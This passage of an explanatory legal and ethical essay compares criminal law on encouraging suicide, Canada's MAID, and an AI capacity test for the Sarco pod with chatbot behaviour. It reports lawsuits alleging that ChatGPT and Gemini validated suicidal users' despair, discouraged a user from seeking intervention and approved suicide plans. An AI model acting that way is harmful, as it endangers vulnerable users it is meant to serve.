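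The trial judge found those messages reckless but did not find that they caused Roy's death. He convicted Carter because, when Roy became frightened and stopped during the attempt, she told him by phone to go back. The charge was involuntary manslaughter, which in Massachusetts means causing a death by reckless conduct. The prosecution therefore had to prove that she knew of a grave danger and chose to run the risk, but not that she wanted him to die.

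Carter argued that the First Amendment protected her words. The court disagreed and, in a passage quoted by the Free Speech Center, limited the crime to "wanton or reckless pressuring of a vulnerable person" that overpowers the will to live and results in death. Minnesota's prosecutors had failed to connect their defendant's speech to a separate crime, because suicide wasn't one. In Massachusetts the crime was manslaughter, which people can commit in many ways, usually without speaking. The judges held that Carter couldn't escape liability merely because she had used words.

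Melnick (2019) argues that Carter's messages fit none of the exceptions to free speech and that the court failed to apply strict scrutiny properly. The objection has some force, because it is hard to define when one person has overpowered another's will, and a death can lead people to assume that this happened. But the trial judge limited the basis for the conviction. He did not blame the earlier texts for the death and relied instead on an instruction Carter gave at the moment when Roy had changed his mind. In an earlier ruling in the same case, the court had also said that the case did not involve someone comforting, or even helping, a mature adult with a terminal illness who had decided to die.

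Several families describe a moment when the person hesitated. Adam Raine wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would stop him, and ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to. Jonathan Gavalas said he was terrified, and Gemini allegedly told him he was choosing to arrive. If a person who knew the danger had written those replies, *Commonwealth v. Carter* would be a better guide than *Melchert-Dinkel*, at least in Massachusetts.

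### The Carr ruling in Australia

Since 2006, Australian federal law has made it a crime to use a phone or the internet to send material that counsels or incites suicide, or that gives instructions on a method, if the sender intends someone to use it for that purpose. By 2023, all six states had legalised voluntary assisted dying, the Australian term for lawful medical assistance in dying. Nicholas Carr, a Melbourne doctor, asked the Federal Court whether the ban also applied to these state schemes.

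In November 2023 Justice Wendy Abraham ruled in *Carr v. Attorney-General* that "suicide", in its ordinary meaning of intentionally ending one's own life, includes a death under Victoria's assisted dying scheme. The federal ban prevailed where state law allowed doctors to send information that federal law prohibited.

Under the ruling, a doctor can still tell a patient by phone that the assisted dying scheme exists, because this neither counsels suicide nor explains a method. But a doctor who explained by video how to take the prescribed substance risked a fine of more than A$300,000. Clinicians therefore hold the riskier conversations in person, which is hard on dying patients who live hundreds of kilometres from the nearest willing doctor.

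Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill in 2024 to exempt lawful assisted dying from the ban. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2025 election, and the ban still applied in mid-2025. Under Western Australian and Queensland law, much as in California, an assisted death isn't suicide, but these definitions apply only to state law and can't change a federal offence.

*Carr* shows the problem with a ban that treats an anonymous stranger on a forum the same as a doctor following a legal procedure. Chatbots communicate over the internet, so the same federal offence could cover someone who deliberately used one to send such material. A company whose chatbot gives a general account of the law would normally lack the necessary intent.

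### The Carrier allegations as an exercise

To make comparison easier, the law is applied here to one set of messages, as if everything in the complaint about Alice Carrier's death were true and a person, not ChatGPT, had written the replies. No court has made either finding. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the situation heartbreaking and told reporters that the company was reviewing the suit, according to JURIST. He said the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

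| Alleged conduct | Nearest legal category | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A long factual answer about misuse of a medicine | Information | Whether it gave her practical help with a suicide |
| Agreeing that crisis lines can "feel downright dangerous" | None, taken alone | Whether it was part of a longer effort to encourage her |
| Replying that "maybe this is just the end" | Encouragement | Whether it went beyond sympathy |
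| Giving a chat the title "Trying Again Together" | Encouragement, at most | Whether it approved of another attempt or only summarised her message |
| Alerting nobody | Omission | Whether the writer had a legal duty to act |

The case for aiding is weak. The factual answer could count as aid if it supplied what she needed, but the complaint doesn't connect it with how she died. An offer to keep her company is not practical help with suicide, even if it kept her from calling someone.

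The reply more plausibly counts as encouragement. Carrier had just written that death was the only way to stop the pain, and the chatbot agreed that this might be the end. It didn't tell her to do anything, so a Canadian judge might find that it did not actively induce her. California's word "encourages" fits the reply somewhat better. Under *Melchert-Dinkel*, the First Amendment would probably protect it. Under *Commonwealth v. Carter*, prosecutors would have to show pressure that overpowered her will, and agreeing with her despair is different from repeatedly demanding that she act. The alleged reply to Mathias Habib, who asked directly whether he should end his life, would be much stronger evidence of counselling.

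The context could also help either side. Tech Justice Law quotes an earlier message, "I won't help you die." The lawyers call this a lie because the other replies isolated her and validated her darkest thoughts. A human defendant would cite the message, and the crisis number he had given her, as evidence that he never wanted her to die. A prosecutor would answer that people can say one thing and do another.

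The failure to alert anyone would probably not be a crime, because criminal law in Canada and California generally doesn't punish a stranger for doing nothing. In Tech Justice Law's press release about the suit, Kristie Carrier said that if a suicidal person approached her, people would expect her to help. Quebec, where Alice lived, is unusual in imposing a civil duty to help anyone whose life is in peril, either in person or by calling for help. It is unclear how that duty would apply to a company reading messages from another country, and Alice's mother sued under California law.

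Alice's girlfriend, Gabrielle Rogers, was worried about her and asked ChatGPT for guidance. She says it "basically kept telling me everything would be fine". False reassurance to a third person could be dangerous, but it does not counsel or aid suicide.

### Whose intent would count

The exercise assumed a human author because these crimes depend on what someone intended, knew or disregarded. Software isn't a legal person in Canada or California, so a prosecutor can't charge ChatGPT with a crime.

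In ordinary speech, people attribute intentions to software, such as when they say a chess program wants to trap a queen, and this is reasonable if the program pursues the same goal whatever its opponent does. ChatGPT's replies to Carrier don't show such a steady aim. It urged her to seek help, gave her a number, agreed with her objections and validated her despair, which looks more like a model following the latest message than one working towards her death. Her lawyers allege a steadier aim of keeping her in the conversation. Even if they are right, that aim belongs to the product's design and isn't an intention that she should die.

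A court would therefore look for intent in the people involved. The simplest case would be a person who deliberately used a chatbot to urge someone else to die. That person's intent would count, and the chatbot would be a tool, like the forums Melchert-Dinkel used.

Companies can also be guilty of crimes. In *FEN v. State* (2016), the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld a jury's verdict that Final Exit Network, a nonprofit that advocates for a right to die, had assisted a suicide. In Canada, a company is guilty of an offence that requires intent only if a senior officer takes part in it, directs others to commit it, or knows that a representative is committing it and fails to take reasonable steps to stop them. Representatives are people such as employees, agents and contractors, not software. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI had read Carrier's messages.

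The families could instead point to decisions about training. If executives released a model knowing that it tended to validate whatever users said, they may have foreseen that it would eventually do so with a suicidal user. But foreseeing that someone among hundreds of millions of users will be harmed isn't the same as deliberately encouraging that person's suicide. A carmaker knows that some of its customers will die in crashes, but it doesn't intend their deaths. The Canadian test of consciously disregarding a risk fits these facts better, though *Hamilton* also requires deliberate encouragement or active inducement.

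California bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but the plaintiff still has to prove that someone acted "deliberately" under section 401.

The Shamblins' manslaughter theory has a better chance on this point because involuntary manslaughter can rest on criminal negligence. Companies have been convicted of involuntary manslaughter in California. In 2020, the power company Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts over a wildfire that its equipment had started. The Shamblins would still have to prove that OpenAI's negligence was extreme and that it caused their son's death.

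Legislators can remove the need to prove intent by placing duties directly on the company, as California did with SB 243. Canada introduced a bill in June 2026 that would make chatbot providers liable for harms, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide* (2026). Such laws fit the alleged failures better than section 241 does, because a company can neglect a suicidal user without anyone there intending the user to die.

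## Can a chatbot's advice be compared with assisted dying?

Canadian law lets health professionals tell people about medical assistance in dying (MAID), as long as they don't urge anyone to have it. In September 2025 the American commentator Tucker Carlson asked Sam Altman whether he could imagine ChatGPT supporting suicide where the law allows it. They had been discussing the Raine lawsuit, and Altman had just said that ChatGPT's official position was that suicide is bad. Carlson replied that suicide was legal in Canada and Switzerland, and that many thousands of Canadians had died with government help.

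In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), Altman answered that OpenAI respects the laws of different societies. If a country required doctors to present assisted dying to terminally ill people, he could imagine ChatGPT explaining the law, listing resources and adding "here's why you really might not want to". He distinguished this from a depressed child having suicidal thoughts. He said he was thinking on the spot and might change his mind. He thought ChatGPT shouldn't advocate an assisted death, but could tell a terminally ill adult that it was in their "option space".

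The transcript is garbled here. It reads "I don't think I can imagine", but Altman seems to have meant "I can imagine", and Fortune understood him that way too. He soon removed most of the doubt by saying of a very sick adult near the end of life that "we probably should present the whole option space".

Carlson then asked whether ChatGPT could also answer a suicidal person's questions about methods without judgement. Altman said this wasn't what he meant. He suggested giving less freedom to minors and perhaps to adults in a fragile state by refusing such questions even when the user says they are for a story or medical research.

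### No written exception

OpenAI does not seem to have turned Altman's idea into a rule. Its *Model Spec* (2025), in the version dated October 27, almost seven weeks after the interview, forbids its models to "encourage or enable self-harm". That section has no exception for assisted dying, and the rule has the highest rank, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch it off. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), which summarize later changes through August 2026, describe new rules for teenagers but don't mention assisted dying.

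Under a separate rule for medical and legal subjects, ChatGPT should give information but not definitive advice that a licensed professional ought to give. Together, these rules appear to let ChatGPT explain who can apply for MAID in Ontario, but not tell a user that she should apply.

They are less clear about someone who asks about MAID and also sounds suicidal. ChatGPT should respond protectively when the context "strongly suggests a credible risk" to the user's life. Both a cancer patient who writes that she wants to die before Christmas and a man whose wife left him that morning could fit that description, though she may need the address of a clinic and he needs someone to come over.

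### Consistency and local law

Carlson objects that a company can't call suicide bad and then accept it wherever the law allows it. If a despairing man in Texas should live, he shouldn't get a different answer after moving to Toronto. A company that changes its answer from one country to another is following the law but hasn't explained why suicide is bad.

This is a good objection to Altman's flat statement that suicide is bad, but it is less effective against a more careful view. Most suicidal crises pass, and someone who survives one may live for decades. A woman who has only weeks to live, and who has wanted an assisted death for months, has much less to gain from waiting. It is therefore consistent to protect the person in crisis while giving the dying woman information about assisted death. Canada's Track 2 is a harder case for Altman because it includes people who could also live for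 decades. His example was a terminally ill patient, so he never had to say what ChatGPT should tell a 45-year-old with chronic pain.

One argument for having a chatbot follow local law on assisted dying is that OpenAI serves many countries, whose parliaments and courts have reached opposite decisions about it, and nobody elected the company to overrule them. Another is that patients can't give informed consent to any treatment without knowing the lawful alternatives, which is why some Canadian clinicians mention MAID to patients who might qualify.

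But the law mostly settles what a chatbot may say, not what would be good for a particular user to read. For example, reciting the MAID criteria to someone in a suicidal crisis is lawful. Local laws also differ on who may start a conversation about assisted dying. In New Zealand, a chatbot that presented "the whole option space" to every dying user would be raising the subject first, which a doctor there may not do. A chatbot that discusses assisted dying only when asked mostly avoids this problem.

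Altman also told Carlson that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. That can conflict with local law, since most of the world's users might reject something that Canada allows. When it does, local law is the better guide because a user can look it up.

### What opponents and providers say

Many opponents of assisted dying believe that MAID and a chatbot's approval of suicide both imply that some lives aren't worth the effort of saving. In a leaflet, *This Is A Call To Conscience!*, the American disability-rights group Not Dead Yet similarly accused suicide-prevention specialists of throwing "old, ill and disabled people out of the lifeboat". Suppose a paralysed man tells a chatbot that he is a burden, and it agrees that his wish to die makes sense. He then tells a clinic the same thing, and it assesses him for MAID. A healthy man with the same wish would expect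 both the chatbot and the clinic to try to stop him.

The argument is strongest when the listener treats the disability as a sufficient explanation and asks no further questions. Opponents of legalisation have also gained some support among specialists. In *Finally a Suicide Prevention Organization Opposes Assisted Suicide* (2025), the website Humanize welcomed a new position statement from the International Association for Suicide Prevention but complained that the association's opposition to legalisation was equivocal.

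If opponents are right, a chatbot should probably not discuss MAID as an option. That would protect some suggestible people, but a dying woman in Ontario would have to look elsewhere for facts about a lawful service, perhaps on a forum where strangers also discuss suicide methods. A chatbot can explain the procedure to her without agreeing that her life is no longer worth living.

MAID providers answer that the two differ in process. MAID requires two clinicians and gives the patient repeated chances to withdraw, whereas ChatGPT allegedly approved of Zane Shamblin's plans in a single night while he was drinking. Compassion & Choices' *Suicide Prevention Association Concludes Medical Aid in Dying is Not Suicide* (2017) presents the American campaigners' version of this argument.

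*CEJA Report Was Flawed, Including Use of ‘Physician-Assisted Suicide’*, a contribution to Psychiatric News, adds that terminally ill patients who ask for aid in dying differ from people whose mental illness leads to suicide in how much they despair, why they want to die and how openly they talk about it. Openness is the most useful difference here, because someone who applies for MAID has to tell at least two clinicians and a witness, while Sophie Rottenberg told only ChatGPT.

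The providers' argument depends on clinicians carrying out the process well, and they sometimes don't, as the hurried approval of Mrs. B in Ontario shows. Another problem is that if the process is all that separates an assisted death from a suicide, a developer could try to build it into software, as the inventor of the Sarco capsule has proposed.

### Can anyone tell the two groups apart?

In 2017 the American Association of Suicidology, a professional body for people who study and prevent suicide, published its *Statement Clarifying the Distinction Between “Suicide” and “Physician Aid in Dying”*, which lists 15 differences. According to the statement, a patient who seeks aid in dying is already dying, would typically prefer to live and often feels closer to her family, whereas a suicidal person tends to be isolated and can't see how things might change. Other differences concern safeguards,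 such as screening for depression. The association concluded that legal assisted deaths should not count as suicides, though it acknowledged an "undetermined amount of overlap".

*Development of the AAS Statement on "Suicide" and "Physician Aid in Dying"* (Battin, 2026) describes how the association wrote its statement. Eight interested members produced separate drafts, and then five experts who seemed likely to object reviewed the work. None of the five opposed the statement altogether. Consulting likely critics was sensible, but the statement's list of differences still has weaknesses. An assisted death carries less stigma and needs no investigation partly because it is legal, so those differences are weak evidence about the wish to die. The list also fits Oregon better than Canada, because the association describes suicide as cutting short "a life that could have continued indefinitely",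 which is close to the situation of many people in Track 2. Its account of American waiting periods is also out of date, since California cut its wait from 15 days to 48 hours in 2022.

In February 2023 the American Association of Suicidology retired the statement during a review of all its public positions. It announced in *AAS Update on Physician Assisted Death Previous Statement* (2023) that a task force would consider what should follow. Not Dead Yet, which had protested against the statement, welcomed the decision in *Good Old News*. But in 2026 a page on the association's website repeated the statement's description of suicide and MAID as "conceptually, medically, and legally different phenomena". It is unclear whether the task force was involved.

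Three American psychiatrists, Scott Kim, Yeats Conwell and Eric Caine, had criticized the statement in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2018. According to BioEdge's *Is suicide different from physician assisted death?*, they argued that people who receive an assisted death for a psychiatric disorder closely resemble people who die by suicide. These patients all have a mental illness, and most have attempted suicide and are lonely or isolated. In one Dutch case, a man survived a suicide attempt and received an assisted death during the same hospital stay. This criticism applies less to MAID as long as Canada excludes people whose only condition is a mental illness. But the psychiatrists added that terminally ill patients also often report despair and a loss of meaning, which makes despair a poor way to distinguish them from people who die by suicide.

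Szabat and Piasecki (2023), in *What is Wrong with the American Association of Suicidology Statement?*, object on more philosophical grounds that the distinction relies on questionable standards of objectivity and rationality. A chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, *Suicide Prevention and the Expansion of Medical Assistance in Dying* (2024), goes further, concluding that a clear distinction has no empirical justification and that there are no ethical grounds for responding differently to people who request MAID and people who are suicidal.

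Jitender Sareen, a psychiatrist, told Canada's parliamentary committee on MAID that if mental illness alone qualified someone for it, psychiatrists would have to decide whether to send a person with suicidal thoughts for an assisted death or admit them to hospital (openparliament.ca). A psychiatrist making that decision can at least examine the patient, phone a relative and check the medical history, while a chatbot has to rely mostly on what the user types.

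Telling MAID applicants from people in a suicidal crisis is harder for a chatbot because the second group is probably much larger. If ChatGPT had 10 million weekly users in Canada, a figure assumed here for illustration, OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 percent would mean that 15,000 Canadians a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Canada resolved 22,535 MAID requests in 2024, or about 433 a week. Suppose everyone behind those requests also asked ChatGPT about dying, and it classified 95 percent of each group correctly. It would recognise 411 MAID applicants and mistake 750 suicidal people for applicants, so nearly two-thirds of the people it treated as applicants would be in a suicidal crisis. The calculation is rough, partly because one person may raise suicide in many different weeks, but the imbalance is so large that it would probably remain with better figures.

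The harm from these mistakes depends on how the chatbot replies. If it explains how to ask a doctor about MAID and also asks whether the user is safe tonight, the clinicians can still catch the error. If it doesn't ask about safety because it has classed the user as a patient making a reasonable choice, the error may go unnoticed. A chatbot should therefore not use its guess about the user to decide whether to check for danger.

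### The features side by side

The comparison is clearer when it covers the whole procedure, from who may ask to who answers for a mistake.

| Feature | MAID in Canada | A general chatbot such as ChatGPT | Could engineering close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Clinicians judge the illness and decline, and discuss the suffering | The user describes a condition that the chatbot can't examine | No, not without records and an examination |
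| Identity and age | Clinicians know who the patient is and that she is at least 18 | An account, a stated age and sometimes an estimate by software | Mostly, at a cost in privacy |
| Capacity | Assessors question the patient about this decision and can return another day | No assessment, though some replies respond to signs of confusion | Partly, by flagging warning signs for a person |
| Voluntariness | Assessors talk to the patient, often alone, and may consult others | The chatbot can't check for pressure, and its own replies may add to it | Partly, by reducing sycophancy |
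| Alternatives | Clinicians must explain ways to relieve suffering | The chatbot can list treatments but not provide them | Partly, through direct links to services |
| Second opinion | An independent clinician must agree in writing | None | Only by bringing in a human |
| Waiting time | At least 90 days in Track 2, usually; no minimum in Track 1 | A reply within seconds | Yes, but a delay alone assesses nothing |
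| Withdrawal | At any time and in any way | No procedure, and a reply may treat hesitation as readiness | Yes, through training |
| Records | Clinicians must file reports | The company holds logs that outsiders rarely see | Yes, if the company shares them lawfully |
| Accountability | Named clinicians answer to regulators and courts | No professional answers for a particular reply | No, this needs law |

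Engineers could probably do the most good by closing the gap on withdrawal. A company can train a chatbot to treat any sign of doubt as a reason to slow down and involve another person. This doesn't require a diagnosis or proof of identity, and it would have applied to Adam Raine's wish to leave a sign for his family and to Jonathan Gavalas's terror of dying. A false alarm would do little harm, because the user can say they are safe.

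A waiting period is easier to program but would do less good. Canada's 90-day wait gives assessors time to meet the patient again and consult specialists. A chatbot that refused to discuss dying for 90 days would leave the user alone with the problem. A second model is also a poor substitute for a second clinician, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes and neither model can visit the patient.

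Engineers can do little to provide accountability. Altman told Carlson that he should be held accountable for ChatGPT's moral rules. That is a decent answer about the rules, but a clinician who provides MAID is responsible for one patient she knows by name. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of medical AI, has said that ChatGPT was never meant to replace expert advice, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. If so, ChatGPT shouldn't be making the judgements in the first half of the table.

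Even a chatbot with every feature in the table couldn't lawfully provide MAID, because Parliament's exemption covers doctors and nurse practitioners. A closer comparison is with the first conversation, when a patient tells a nurse or family doctor that she wants to die, before any assessment. *Taking One's Own Life in Hospital?* describes the University Hospital Basel in Switzerland, which has separate policies for assisted suicide requests and suicide prevention. When a patient wants to discuss assisted suicide, staff should listen openly and without judgement, preferably without delay, and call in a more experienced colleague if they feel unsure. A chatbot can imitate the open listening, but for most of the people in the lawsuits, no experienced person was called in.

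### One question from three people

Suppose three people in Ontario each ask ChatGPT, "Can I get MAID, and how do I ask for it?" One is a 74-year-old woman with advanced cancer. Another is a 38-year-old man with severe depression and no other illness. The third is a 16-year-old boy who has told it that he is 30 and has cancer.

The woman should get a direct answer. ChatGPT can explain the main conditions, tell her that a doctor or nurse practitioner can start the process, and mention the provincial service that connects patients with willing clinicians. It should also ask what is troubling her most, because a palliative care team may be able to relieve bad pain this week whether or not she wants MAID. It shouldn't tell her that she qualifies, because that requires an examination, and she might tell her children before finding out that ChatGPT was wrong. Replying only with a suicide hotline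 number would treat a lawful medical question as an emergency and discourage her from asking again.

The man asks his question in the same words, so the right answer depends on the rest of the conversation. If he wrote an hour earlier that he had lost his job and couldn't go on, ChatGPT should first ask whether he is thinking of ending his life now and whether anyone is with him. It should also give him the number for the suicide crisis helpline, 988, which works across Canada. OpenAI has told the Canadian government that it will do more to direct users to local helplines when it knows where they are.

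He also deserves a true answer to his question. Mental illness alone does not currently qualify a person for MAID. But a bare "no" could sound like another refusal of help, and he might conclude that he has to act alone. ChatGPT could explain the rule, tell him that it is not a judgement on how much he is suffering, and ask what treatment he has had. If he asks whether the rule will change, ChatGPT should say that the exclusion will lapse in March 2027 unless Parliament acts, without presenting the date as something to wait for.

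If he mentions no distress, ChatGPT can't distinguish him from a student writing an essay. It could still ask whether he is asking for himself, which a student can answer in one word. Even if he has mentioned distress, the model may miss it, as chatbots often missed earlier warning signs in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

The boy is the hardest case because his false account could read exactly the same as the woman's true one. OpenAI tells its models to take extra care over suicide and self-harm with users under 18 (*Updating Model Spec with teen protections*), but the software has to identify those users first. In *A bad reason for ChatGPT to talk about suicide*, Pederson (2025) doubts that age restrictions will do much, calling similar efforts by social media companies "woefully inadequate".

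So the answer to the woman has to be reasonably safe for him too. A general description of MAID largely is. He would learn that he must be 18 and that clinicians will assess him in person, and nobody can pass those checks by typing a false age. Details of the drugs would not be safe, nor would a warm remark that choosing death can be an act of courage. The woman loses very little if ChatGPT leaves those out, because her doctor can explain the procedure. ChatGPT might also identify the boy by asking a few follow-up questions about his illness and treatment, although some teenagers lie well.

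Even with this approach, learning that the state helps some people to die might make death seem more acceptable to a suicidal boy, as opponents of MAID fear. But he can learn that from the news, and a chatbot that also asks how he is doing gives him one more chance to tell someone he is suicidal.

### How language models answer

As of early December 2026, no known published study had tested how current chatbots answer questions about MAID. The available studies are mostly old, and each covers only part of the problem.

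*Challenges of GPT-3-based Conversational Agents for Healthcare* (2023) reports a small safety test in which each model gave three replies to each of seven questions. In one question, a patient asked whether to give up and die in peace. Annotators marked each reply 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe, and the averages for this question ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. With so few replies, one or two different judgements could change those averages a lot. The standard was also strict. Models were supposed to give no answer about ending the patient's life, so annotators might have marked as unsafe even the careful explanation of local law that Altman later imagined.

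A question on the Japanese medical licensing exam is more realistic. A 75-year-old man with lung cancer, nearly bedridden at home and in worsening pain, begs his doctor to let him die today. The candidate has to choose among five replies, including an offer to help him die right away and a question about why he feels that way. *Evaluating GPT-4 and ChatGPT on Japanese Medical Licensing Examinations* (2023) found that language models sometimes chose answers that Japanese doctors must never give, including suggestions of euthanasia. Asking why is clearly the best reply, since his pain may be treatable. It is also a good reply to a suicidal person, which fits the Cambridge chapter's view that both groups need a similar response, at least at first.

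The models in both studies are now several generations old. Newer models almost never endorsed suicide in Transluce's simulations, so they would probably not offer to help the man die. It is less certain whether they would ask about his pain, because chatbots in the 2026 tests seldom asked what was stopping someone from getting help.

*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) tested GPT-4o with two sets of questions designed to expose bias. A substantial proportion of the answers, on subjects such as pain management and access to care, showed bias related to ethnicity, age or diagnosis. Because the questions were designed to provoke bias, the results don't show how often ordinary patients would encounter it, and OpenAI has since removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Such bias still matters for assisted dying. If a chatbot gives an 85-year-old a bleaker account of pain treatment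 than it would give a 50-year-old, she may choose MAID on the basis of worse information, even if the chatbot never encourages her to die.

Researchers have also tried giving AI part of the work of official reviewers. *Exploring the role of AI in classifying, analyzing, and generating case reports* describes models trained on 72 published reports of Dutch assisted-dying cases to sort them by the criteria in Dutch law, and another model that wrote fictional cases. This is much easier than assessing a patient, because a committee had already investigated each case and written down what mattered. The software did not have to find out whether a patient was hiding depression or was afraid of a relative.

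A useful test of current chatbots would use pairs of conversations that end with the same question about MAID, with only one of the two users showing signs of a suicidal crisis. Clinicians could check whether the chatbot described the law correctly, offered real alternatives and asked about immediate danger. They should count it as an error to give a dying patient only a hotline number, because otherwise a company could get a perfect score by refusing to discuss MAID with anyone. Giving a suicidal user only the application procedure should count as a much worse error.

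### The Sarco capacity test

Philip Nitschke, an Australian campaigner for assisted dying, invented the Sarco, a capsule for assisted suicide. He wants software to take over one of the most difficult steps in assisted dying, judging whether a person has the capacity to decide. *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide* (Farrant, January 2026) reports his view that AI could one day replace the psychiatrists who assess people seeking an assisted death.

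Nobody is publicly known to have died after relying on such a test. A 64-year-old American woman was the first person to use the Sarco, in Switzerland in 2024. The software wasn't ready, so a Dutch psychiatrist assessed her, according to Gizmodo's *Controversial Swiss Suicide Pod Gets an AI-Powered Mental Fitness Upgrade*. Swiss police later arrested Florian Willet, an advocate of assisted suicide who had been present. Nitschke now plans to include the test in a new version for couples. TechSpot's *Swiss suicide pod now uses AI* describes this as a plan, although its title suggests that it has already happened. A person who passed would have 24 hours to use the pod before having to take the test again.

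Nitschke has a reasonable complaint about the present system. He told the Daily Mail, as quoted by Futurism, that the traditional method is "talking to a psychiatrist for five minutes". An assessment that short would give weak protection. Software could ask everybody the same questions, take longer over them and keep a full record. It also wouldn't refuse someone because of a doctor's religious beliefs. Psychiatrists disagree about difficult cases, so their judgement isn't a perfect standard for judging the software.

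That disagreement also makes the software hard to build and check. Developers would need many assessments that experts accept as correct, and the experts haven't fully settled what they are assessing. Gareth Owen, a professor at King's College London who studies mental capacity, distinguishes choosing a treatment from choosing to die. The college's *Should Assisted Dying be considered a "treatment"?* (2026) quotes him on the need for British psychiatrists to be clear about which they are judging. Mistakes would also be hard to discover, because anyone the software wrongly passed would be dead and couldn't be interviewed again.

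Repeated attempts also raise the chance that someone without capacity will pass the test. If the test wrongly passes such a person 10 percent of the time and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. A developer could limit attempts, but a determined person might use another name or learn the expected answers from a forum. A psychiatrist who met the same patient five times would be more likely to grow suspicious.

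Passing the test would also show only that a person has capacity, and someone can understand a decision while being pressed to make it. This is especially worrying in a device for couples. A husband who is ill may want his healthy wife to die with him, and she may agree because she can't bear to refuse. A careful assessor would see her alone, ask when the idea first came up and perhaps speak to her sister. An on-screen test can include the same questions, but it can't rule out that he is in the next room or told her what to write.

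The 24-hour limit is better than a pass that never expires, but it leaves time for someone to drink heavily or change their mind. Canada's final consent check would give that person another chance to stop.

SPUC, a British group that campaigns against abortion and assisted suicide, calls the plan "chilling" in *Dr Death proposes double suicide pod for couples with an AI psychiatrist*. The group would oppose an assisted death even after the most careful human assessment, so a more accurate test wouldn't change its mind. Supporters of assisted dying have separate reasons to object, because they defend it largely by pointing to the clinicians who assess each request. Software could still help those clinicians by flagging contradictions in a patient's answers, or sudden changes from week to week, for them to ask the patient about.
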